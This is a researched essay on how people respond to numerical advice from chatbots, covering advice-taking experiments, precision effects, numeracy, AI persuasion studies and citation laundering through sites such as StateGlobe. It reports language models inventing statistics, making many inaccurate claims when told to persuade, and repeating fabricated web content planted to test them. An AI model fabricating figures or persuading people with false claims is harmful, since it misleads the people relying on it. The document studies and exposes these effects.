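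Other studies have found the opposite preference. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites evidence that people adjust less to the same advice when they believe it is statistical. It is unclear whether either result applies to chatbots. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer mentioned mathematics, an equation or a calculation. A chatbot may estimate a start-up cost of $412,000 without using any of these.

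The advice about the photograph was almost perfect, so people who gave it more weight became more accurate. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) also tested bad advice. About 1,500 participants across three experiments counted the people in photographs of crowds. The researchers attributed the advice to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by about 0.11, and by a further 0.04 for hard photographs. In the second, where each participant saw both labels, the label made a clear difference only for hard photographs.

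In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. This lowered the weight people gave it by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm, so people partly recognised the bad advice and penalised the algorithm more for it. They may have done so only when counting was easy. The article reports an interaction of −0.146 between advice quality and difficulty. If Bogert and colleagues coded quality the same way throughout, this cancels the entire reduction for hard photographs, although they do not draw that conclusion. People are most likely to ask a chatbot for numbers that they find hard to estimate themselves.

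### A pension portfolio from GPT-4

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied advice from actual language models. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a small bonus that depended on simulated returns. They then saw one of two AI recommendations, assigned at random, and could revise their choices. The aggressive recommendation, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 30 percent in one of the two riskiest products, while the conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 5 percent in that product. Participants knew only that the advice came from an AI.

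For a portfolio, the weight on advice is how far a person moves in the direction of the recommendation, as a share of the full distance to it. The average was 0.41. About a fifth of the participants changed nothing, and the average among the rest was 0.51.

A second measure compares the final portfolios of the two randomly assigned groups, to exclude changes people would have made anyway. On average, these portfolios differed 37 percent as much as the recommendations did. For example, the aggressive recommendation put 20 percentage points more into the riskiest products than the conservative one, and people who saw it ended up with 8 points more in those products than the other group. Adding a paragraph that explained the recommendation made no detectable difference.

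The researchers sent each model the same prompt 100 times and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. The models had a table of past returns and risks, so the percentages were not fully fabricated, but the table clearly did not determine them. A saver who asked once would probably have received a different portfolio, and might have moved about as far towards it.

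Some people may have resisted the advice because they wrongly thought their own portfolio was better. Twenty-seven percent of participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3 percent. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for the others. However, the researchers asked about this belief only at the end, so participants may have formed it afterwards to justify their choice.

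### Two AI advisers

The restaurant owner might get one figure from her bank's software and another from her own chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) simulated this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* with 69 participants in a university course, who played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert, but they had written all the numbers in advance.

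| Adviser | Weight, all rounds pooled | Weight, averaged by person |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The two methods rank the advisers in opposite orders. The pooled method finds the single weight that best fits all the final forecasts, so rounds with a large gap between the first forecast and the advice count for much more. For example, if someone ignores advice that is 10 away from her first forecast, and in another round moves 80 towards advice that is 100 away, her average weight is 0.4 but her pooled weight is 0.79. The margins of error are also wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the company AI), so the experiment does not show that people prefer any of the three advisers.

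The higher pooled figures suggest that people moved proportionally further when the advice was further away, which is worrying if the advice is very wrong. Earlier research suggested that distant advice gets less weight. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports a different pattern from six experiments, so the question is not settled.

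When both AIs gave advice, the best-fitting weights for the final forecast were 0.35 on the person's first forecast, 0.37 on the company AI's and 0.28 on the personal AI's. Someone who started at 400 and saw 600 from the company AI and 500 from the personal AI would end up at about 502. An adviser can be designed to exploit these weights. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri deliberately made the company AI's error equal and opposite to the personal AI's, so that the average of the two forecasts was exactly right. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 under ordinary advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

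Forecasts improved after the advice in every part of the game. In the first eight rounds, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6. No group revised its forecasts without advice, so part of the improvement could have come from a second look at the task. The size of the improvement also depends on how accurate the prewritten numbers were.

### Advice in words

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested AI advice that contained no numerical estimate. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice.) Each of 377 Americans saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's classification, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 76 percent of the time. It correctly classified 83 percent of the people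 who were over 21 and 70 percent of those who were under.

These rates let us calculate how far someone should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. An "over" is 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, times as likely for a person over 21 as for one under, so it should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by about 2.8. The table compares the results with what participants did. The middle two rows use approximate starting points.

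| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's message | Final belief | By Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over | about 53% | 69% |
| about 55% | Under | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under | 78% | 91% |

People who were unsure moved much less than the rule prescribes, and people who were nearly certain moved much more. Neither response is necessarily irrational. The calculation assumes that participants' first beliefs were well calibrated, but those beliefs pointed to the right answer only 62 percent of the time. Someone who says 2.5 percent is probably wrong more often than that, and so has good reason to become less certain when the AI disagrees. The calculation also assumes that the AI and the person make independent mistakes, though the same misleading photograph could lead both to the wrong answer. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is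 no single correct Bayesian answer for the half of participants who never learned the AI's accuracy.

Participants who were told the AI's accuracy updated in almost the same way as those who were not. This does not necessarily show that people ignore information about reliability, because the informed group may not have absorbed it. At the end, they put the AI's overall accuracy at 68 percent on average, and the uninformed group put it at 67. The advice helped overall, raising the share of beliefs on the right side of 50 percent from 61.8 to 66.2 percent, but most participants would have done even better by always agreeing with the AI.

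### Anchoring or reasonable updating

Collins argues that researchers are too quick to call it bias when people follow an AI. He examines two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues from 2022, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85 percent accurate, and its accuracy in the practice examples matched that figure. In the first experiment's main task, the researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58 percent. They treated agreement with the wrong predictions as a sign of anchoring bias. Collins thinks the workers were reasonably using what the researchers had told them. The workers could have avoided all harm from the AI's mistakes only by ignoring it, which would also have lost them the benefit of its correct predictions.

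The results of the second experiment support him. Workers with the AI did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong but better when it was right. Conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Collins also thinks people more often follow AI too little than too much. In data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, he found that people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate on average. He also cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two working alone.

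His argument is convincing for systems with a known record. If the best forecasting systems now match superforecasters, most people should give their forecasts a weight well above 0.4. But the argument does not make fabricated numbers harmless, because someone can respond reasonably to a number that looks informative and still end up further from the truth. If half of a chatbot's figures are reliable and half are baseless, a weight of 0.4 is too low for the reliable ones and too high for the baseless ones, and changing the weight for all of them would reduce one error but increase the other.

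An experiment could separate anchoring from updating by showing people the same figures with different explanations of their source. One group would be told that the figure came from a forecasting system with a good record, and another would watch the experimenter draw it at random. Some people in each group would see a high figure and others a low one, as with the two pension portfolios, so that revisions people would have made anyway would not be mistaken for the influence of the number. If people gave the figure a weight of 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, about three quarters of the first group's movement would be a response to the source, and the rest would be anchoring or a wish to please the experimenter.

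*Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a German dissertation on the overuse of worthless advice, used a similar design. Participants gave considerable weight to advice from supposedly competent people, but they also gave some weight to numbers they believed a computer had generated at random. Both the number itself and its source therefore seem to influence people, and the source probably matters more.

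The difference matters once someone learns that a figure has no basis. Suppose the restaurant owner has estimated her start-up cost at $250,000 from published surveys, and then reads the chatbot's $412,000. If she gave that figure the average weight from the pension experiment, she would raise her estimate to about $316,000. If she did so only because she thought the chatbot had data, she should return to $250,000 when she finds out it had none. If the number also works as an anchor, she may settle on an estimate above $250,000 and believe she has fully corrected for the chatbot's figure.

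## What makes a false figure convincing and who notices it

Usually nobody tells the restaurant owner that the chatbot's $412,000 has no basis, so she has to judge the figure mostly from the answer itself. The answer is exact and comes with reasons, which would be fair signs of knowledge in a person.

### Why an exact number sounds informed

If an accountant says that a client's restaurant cost $412,300 to open, a listener will assume he has seen the invoices, because someone repeating gossip would say "about 400,000". The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences with his maxims of conversation, which say that people expect a speaker to give as much information as the listener needs and to have grounds for it. Extra digits are extra information, so a speaker who gives them implies that he has grounds for them.

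In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments on how people judge those who give precise numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes the first, in which volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. The volunteers judged people who gave exact answers, such as 20.85 miles, to be more confident than people who gave rounded ones, such as 21 miles. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes the second, a price-guessing game with 163 paid players. The players saw suggestions from an audience and chose which audience members should advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested prices like $63 to people who had suggested prices like $60.

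This preference is sensible with human advisers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that more precise estimates tended to be more accurate. Precision also carried some information that people's confidence ratings did not. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments on exact and approximate wording, such as "forty-nine minutes" and "around fifty minutes", and found that the impression each made also depended on the setting.

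Precision also affects how much people use advice. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020), a preregistered study of 195 people, found that people's use of advice rose or stayed level as it became more precise, even for the most precise advice. People who used the advice more also thought it was better. The researchers did not manipulate that opinion, so they can't show that it caused the effect, but that explanation fits *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022). Across 129 datasets, only information suggesting that the adviser was good independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

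Extra digits from a language model don't show that the figure rests on better evidence, because the model can produce them without any. An honest accountant needs records to get from "about 400,000" to "412,300", but a model can do it by generating another token or two. The number of digits mostly reflects how people usually write that kind of quantity, so a survival rate gets a decimal place and a start-up cost gets three zeros.

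For famous quantities, though, an exact answer may well be more reliable than a vague one. A model that writes out all nine digits of the speed of light is almost certainly recalling them. Researchers could test how far this extends by asking models for published statistics and comparing the errors of their exact and round answers. For an obscure quantity like the cost of a restaurant in one small town, the owner has no reason to trust a figure more because it is exact.

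She also doesn't get a cue that human advisers tend to give. A human expert who hesitates, or admits to not knowing, prompts the listener to question the advice. Steven Shaw, a psychologist at the Wharton School, points out in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that an AI speaks with confidence and rarely says a subject is outside its area.

### When precision puts experts off

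A number can also be too exact to be credible. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (*The too-much precision effect*, 2016) showed a house listing to 230 amateurs and 223 estate agents in Germany and asked them the most they would pay for the house. The asking price was always close to €980,000, but the number of digits before the final zeros varied from two (€980,000) to eight (€978,781.63 or €981,218.37).

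The amateurs' maximum rose by about €29,500 with each extra digit. The agents' maximum rose at first and then fell. On the fitted curve, it was about €641,000 at two digits, €724,000 at five and €616,000 at eight. Judging by their ratings of the seller, this may be because the agents took moderate precision as a sign of competence and extreme precision as a sign of a lack of it. The test of whether the two groups' curves differ in shape fell just short of statistical significance, both here and in a similar experiment with jewellers, so the evidence for that difference is a little weaker than these figures suggest.

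A later experiment in the same paper is more relevant to chatbots. It involved 85 car mechanics and 94 car salespeople, who had similar amounts of experience with cars but very different amounts of experience selling them. They all considered buying the same used Peugeot. The table shows the average highest price they would pay.

| Seller's asking price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
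| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37, with a reason | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The salespeople offered about €3,000 less when the price included cents, but most of that difference disappeared when the seller gave a reason for the price. The seller claimed to have corrected an expert's valuation for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use, none of which explains the 63 cents. Chatbots readily supply similarly weak reasons, so an experienced banker might at first dismiss a start-up cost of $412,386.52, then accept it after reading a paragraph about permits and kitchen equipment.

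The figures chatbots usually write are not absurdly precise. Both $412,000 and 37.4 percent have three significant digits, and in the house experiment, figures with three influenced both experts and amateurs more than figures with two.

Knowing about cars did not make the mechanics suspicious of the extra digits. The salespeople had experience with both bargaining and car prices, and *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* notes that the earlier research doesn't show which of the two made experts wary. Knowledge of prices is probably more useful than bargaining experience to someone reading a chatbot's answer, because they can check the figure against what they know.

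### What numeracy protects against

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, seems like a defence against false ones. The psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues tested its effects in experiments published in 2006. In one, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jelly bean from either a large bowl, with 9 coloured beans out of 100, or a small one, with 1 out of 10. The small bowl gave the better chance, but about a third of the less numerate people chose the large one, compared with 5 percent of the more numerate. Less numerate people also thought a psychiatric patient more dangerous when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients commit a violent act than when they read that 10 percent do. The wording made little difference to the more numerate.

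In another of the experiments, numerate people made a mistake of their own. Some people rated a bet that offered 7 chances in 36 of winning $9, and others rated the same bet with a loss of 5 cents whenever they didn't win. The highly numerate found the worse bet more attractive, apparently because they compared the $9 with the 5 cents, which made the $9 look large. Less numerate people didn't make that comparison.

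People can also use their skill with numbers to support a conclusion they already prefer. In 2017, Dan Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users got better, but only because the trial had more users. The share who got better was 75 percent among users and 84 percent among non-users. Numerate people were more likely to see this. When the researchers presented the same numbers as the effect of a handgun ban on crime, numerate people interpreted them correctly mainly when the answer suited their politics. Attempts to reproduce this second finding have had mixed results.

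In all these experiments, participants were given the numbers and had to interpret them. Skill at interpreting numbers also helps with a chatbot's answer when two of its figures conflict. A numerate owner will see that if 60 percent of restaurants fail in their first year, 55 percent cannot still be open after five. She will also give little weight to the decimal in a figure like 37.4. But if the chatbot gives only the 60 percent figure, skill with proportions won't reveal that the true figure is below 20 percent. To find that out, she needs to know something about restaurants or look the figure up.

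### More facts, fewer of them true

Chatbots rarely give just one figure, and many facts together may persuade people who would question any single one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most of them talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

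Each model used one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Presenting facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

To test whether the facts were responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions. This is a correlation, and factual arguments also differ from stories in other ways.

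A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims. It rated 81 percent as more accurate than not, but the share fell when models were instructed to use facts. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, and the accurate share dropped from 78 to 62 percent. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 points in one experiment and 10 in another. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conversations. That is six or seven inaccurate claims in a highly persuasive conversation and about one in an ordinary one.

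Professional fact-checkers agreed closely with the automatic ratings on a sample of 198 messages. The sample came from an older version of GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for the other models.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were mostly a by-product of the models making so many claims. Llama 3.1 405B became no more persuasive when they told it to use fabricated information, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The better evidence is that, across the experimental conditions, inaccurate claims were not linked to any additional persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. A false claim therefore seems to have been no more persuasive than a true one. This doesn't show that people missed the false claims, because they may have discounted some of them.

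The experiment is also only indirect evidence about numbers, because the main analysis does not separate figures from other checkable claims. "Hospital waiting lists grew by 12 percent" and "the minister opposed the bill" each count as one claim. Many of the claims were presumably statistics, since the instruction was to give evidence on public policy, but the results do not show whether a figure persuades more than another kind of fact.

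The number of claims matters when people are the persuaders, too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people who made a larger number of checkable claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage over people. But a model can produce claims much faster than anyone can check them. Checking 22 claims at two minutes each would take 44 minutes, while the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average.

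### Puzzles with a tempting wrong number

A political opinion has no correct value, so it is a poor test of whether people catch mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles with numerical answers, taken from a well-known test in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. Suppose a pan and its lid cost $110 together, and the pan costs $100 more than the lid. Most people first think the lid costs $10, but it costs $5. If it cost $10, the pan would cost $110 and the pair $120.

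Some participants had a chatbot next to each puzzle that they could consult if they wanted. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. The three main experiments and a small online sample had 1,372 participants in total.

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles it got right and 31.5 percent of the ones it got wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

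The 80 percent figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. People working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. They consulted the chatbot on 53 percent of the puzzles it got wrong. If having it available made no difference on the other puzzles, consulting it lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 27 percentage points.

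A false first-year failure rate of 60 percent for restaurants can sound plausible, even cautious, to someone who has often heard that 90 percent of them fail.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 percent compared with 65 percent for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

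### Time, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 72 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, about the same as the 75 percent for people with no limit. More time did help people who rejected a wrong answer find the right one. In the pooled data from all experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong still answered correctly about 6 percent of the time with the limit and about 18 percent without it. Some of that gap probably comes from people running out of time, since the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong.

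In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in a control group. It also accepted slightly more of the right answers, 92 percent compared with 88, so it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

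Even so, the group followed 58 percent of the wrong answers. It solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong and 64.2 percent when working without one, so even careful, well-informed people did much worse with a faulty chatbot than with none. Because the experiment introduced the money and the feedback together, it can't show which helped.

People who reject a wrong number may also fail to find the right one. Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2 percent of the time, reached the correct answer 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected its answer but gave another wrong one 7.1 percent of the time. About a quarter of rejections therefore led to another wrong answer.

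Shaw and Nave gave people a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but did not measure numeracy. In the first experiment, people with higher scores were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to. In the second, trust still predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but intelligence did not. In the pooled results, people with higher scores were again somewhat less likely to follow wrong answers, as were people who enjoyed mental effort more.

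People had a better chance of catching an error in these puzzles than they would with a fabricated statistic. Each question contained everything needed to solve it, so a careful person could work out that the lid costs $5 and see that the chatbot was wrong, but nobody can work out the failure rate of restaurants by reasoning alone. However, someone with a business at stake may check more than a volunteer would, and Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments don't fully show how people use AI.

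### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The sensible response to many numerical questions is to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether a chatbot makes people less willing to do so. Shaw and Nave did not examine this question.

The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. The answers were not numbers, so the results apply to invented statistics only by analogy. The researchers chose details that people rarely mention online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. Some stronger models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on most of the questions, so the experiments don't show how often chatbots err in general.

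In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could ask it for advice declined 6 percent. Because the live model sometimes failed to reply, the researchers repeated the experiment with pre-generated wrong answers, and the figures were 44 and 3 percent. When advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, the share of questions declined fell from 35 to 1 percent.

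The answers that replaced "I don't know" were mostly wrong. In the second main study, people without AI were right 28 percent of the time and people with access to it 10 percent, yet average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Half of the participants in that study had money at stake. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. By the penalty formula given earlier for models, they should have answered only if they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. Those with AI advice were right 17 percent of the time and declined 2 percent of the questions, so they lost about six cents per question on average. But their average confidence was 74, so answering was the right choice by their own estimate, and their mistake was believing the advice too much.

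Money did make people more careful in other ways. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right. In a later study that reminded people of the stakes before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2 to 8 percent with AI and from 32 to 41 percent without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who deferred to the advice cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because a participant who had usually got good answers from chatbots could reasonably expect another. Collins made much the same point about the anchoring studies. The result is still troubling in practice, since a user who asks about an obscure local statistic is in much the same position as these participants.

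### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people do better when they use the same assistant repeatedly and can see how often it is wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, 15 about physics and the rest about probability, facts and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

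Only six of the questions were about probability, and people always chose between two given answers, so they never had to estimate a number. Having two options also makes advice easier to reject than it would be with a statistic, because someone who decides that the assistant is wrong can just pick the other answer.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently right assistants persuaded them 67 percent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, the rates were 38 percent for the right assistants and 48 percent for the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues found no real difference between the two kinds of assistant in the two experiments that tested this. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as an assistant proved itself.

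The people without feedback still had some evidence that the assistant could be wrong. Each participant had four conversations before the final question, two of them about questions they had answered correctly and with most confidence. An assistant that was always wrong had therefore argued against both of those answers, but apparently this was not enough to make people distrust it. In the first two experiments, the final question was also the one each participant felt least sure about, which probably made them easier to persuade.

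Jones and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people did recognise a poor human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. People can probably recognise a false figure too, if the error is large and they know the subject. A restaurateur with thirty years' experience would doubt a start-up cost of $40,000 for a restaurant without looking anything up. She would find it much harder to spot an invented figure of $412,000, which is close to the real cost.

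In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. A good record also increased trust in the AI more than it increased trust in the humans. If the same is true of numbers, a chatbot that has given someone several correct statistics will be especially convincing when it makes one up.

The restaurant owner will get feedback on her three figures at different times. She can check the failure rate within minutes, and if the chatbot's 60 percent is wrong, she has good reason to doubt the other two. She will learn the start-up cost from her bills over several months, after she has signed the lease. The forecast will take up to five years to test.

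## How an invented statistic acquires sources

The restaurant owner may pass the chatbot's $412,000 estimate on to other people long before her bills show whether it was right. Suppose she puts it in her loan application, and a local news site covering her plans reports that opening a restaurant in the town costs $412,000. A year later, someone else asks a chatbot the same question. This time the chatbot searches the web, finds the article and cites it. The figure now has a source, although nobody has measured or calculated anything since a model first wrote it.

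*Citation laundering* is the process by which an invented number gains credibility as successive documents cite it. Everyone involved can be honest, because each person only repeats a figure from someone else.

### The StateGlobe experiment

Metehan Yesilyurt set off most of this chain on purpose. He is a researcher at Peec AI, a firm that helps companies appear in chatbots' answers. In March 2026 he registered stateglobe.com and filled it with statistics about digital marketing, online shopping and web technology in 200 countries. A model wrote all the figures, and nobody checked them. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced about 50,000 pages in one day from two sentences of instructions and lists of countries and topics. The whole project, including 15,000 articles that Yesilyurt added later, cost about $50.

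Yesilyurt's first account, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), does not quite match. In it, he reports 60,000 pages, a smaller model called GPT-4.1 nano and a cost of under $10. In both accounts, each dollar paid for at least a thousand pages.

Each page had five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. The prompt asked for projections for 2026 based on industry trends, so the model could write about how Brazilian companies divide their search-marketing budgets without any data on those companies. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), Yesilyurt describes every figure as deliberately false. "Fabricated" would be more accurate, since some of the unchecked guesses may have been close to the truth.

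Within minutes of the launch, OpenAI's GPTBot, a program that collects web pages for training models, found the site and began downloading about one page a second. Another OpenAI program, ChatGPT-User, opens a page when ChatGPT consults it while answering. In the first three hours of detailed tracking, ChatGPT-User made one request. By October, it was making about 72,000 in 30 days.

More than 330 other domains linked to the site by then, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost. Yesilyurt also reports finding his figures in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers.

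### What the counts can show

The 72,000 fetches do not show how many people were misinformed, because ChatGPT may open several pages for one answer and use none of them. Marketing firms also run automated queries to see which sites chatbots cite, so some of the answers may have had no human reader. Google Analytics attributed just over 10,000 visits to ChatGPT over the seven months. Even if all of those visits had come in the last 30 days, there would have been only about one for every seven fetches, so people who received one of the figures probably seldom opened the page it came from.

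Cornelißen lists other reasons for caution. Yesilyurt's employer makes its money from companies that want chatbots to mention them, and his article ends with advice on preparing statistics pages for language models. Outsiders cannot check his measurements, which come from his own tools. He examined only ChatGPT and does not identify the academic paper or the financial group.

It is also uncertain how the figures got from the site into the reports. Yesilyurt thinks ChatGPT was mainly responsible, but some authors could have found a page through an ordinary search, because Google had indexed nearly all of the pages within a week and its ranking updates pushed them down only later. Cornelißen also doesn't describe a chatbot later citing the bank's note or the academic paper for one of the invented figures. That step would complete the circle and is likely, but here it is an inference.

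The homepage had a box explaining that the site was an AI-generated experiment, but Yesilyurt encoded the text so that browsers displayed it but crawlers couldn't read it. His results therefore can't show whether a plain warning would have changed ChatGPT's answers, and they may make ChatGPT look worse than it is.

In 2024, a researcher named Osmanovic Thunström tested AI by inventing an illness, bixonimania, and planting it in a few blog posts and preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The papers contained warnings, including the sentence "this entire paper is made up". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she expected some kind of filter to keep the fake material out, but chatbots picked up both the blogs and the preprints. Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease and it didn't take long*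 adds that peer-reviewed articles then cited the fake papers, and that she suspects some researchers relied on references an AI gave them. The site is a weak source for that claim, but the sequence is what citation laundering would produce.

### Why a chatbot finds the page

StateGlobe's pages eventually almost disappeared from Google's search results after two updates, but ChatGPT kept opening them. Similarly, Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, reports that 28 percent of the pages ChatGPT cites most have no visibility in Google's ordinary results. Many of those pages may be good, but Google's long effort to demote mass-produced pages does not protect someone whose chatbot chooses its sources differently.

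The problem is worse for obscure questions. Hundreds of sites report American inflation, so an invented rate would have to compete with all of them. But a page about search-marketing budgets in Brazil may be the only one on the subject, and it matches the question almost word for word.

Publishers also have a reason to fill their pages with numbers. GMT8 Press' *In‑Depth Analysis Of The “GEO Chaos” Exposed On 315* describes a 2024 study, involving Princeton University, of ways to get text into AI-generated answers. These techniques raised the chance of inclusion by up to 40 percent, and adding statistics and citations was among those that helped. A site owner can do this with invented statistics, which take much less work than real ones. The web also has plenty of machine-written text in which invented statistics could appear. Webrazzi's *ChatGPT’nin çıkışından sonra yayımlanan web sayfalarının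 yüzde 35’i yapay zeka izleri taşıyor* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center study of about 490,000 English-language pages, in which 35 percent of those published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. That figure does not measure how many of the pages are wrong.

Other chatbots have made the same mistake with claims that were not statistics. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post with invented facts about eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results all repeated them, according to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). Futurism reports that Claude was not fooled, and that the other chatbots sometimes noted that the post might be a joke until Germain added a statement to it that it was not satire. Something Inc. describes a test in which Lily Ray, a search-marketing specialist,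 planted an invented update to Google's ranking system in a handful of blog posts. Perplexity and Google's AI summaries presented it as fact within 24 hours.

### A graphic with a paper that does not exist

Readers could trace StateGlobe's figures to a page they could open, but sometimes the source is as fictitious as the number. On 26 August 2026, an account on X posted a chart comparing child homicides by mothers and by fathers to support the claim that women are the main murderers of children. The chart cited a 2016 paper by "Ribaux, L., et al." in *Trauma, Violence, & Abuse*, a real peer-reviewed journal.

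Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) looked up the issue's table of contents and found no author named Ribaux and no article on the subject. The nearest real study it found, a 2017 review in *BMJ Paediatrics Open*, attributes 56.5 percent of child homicides and 77.8 percent of infant homicides to parents. Lead Stories calls these results similar to the chart's, but the review does not separate mothers from fathers, so it cannot confirm or refute the chart. The missing paper shows only that the chart's numbers have no known basis.

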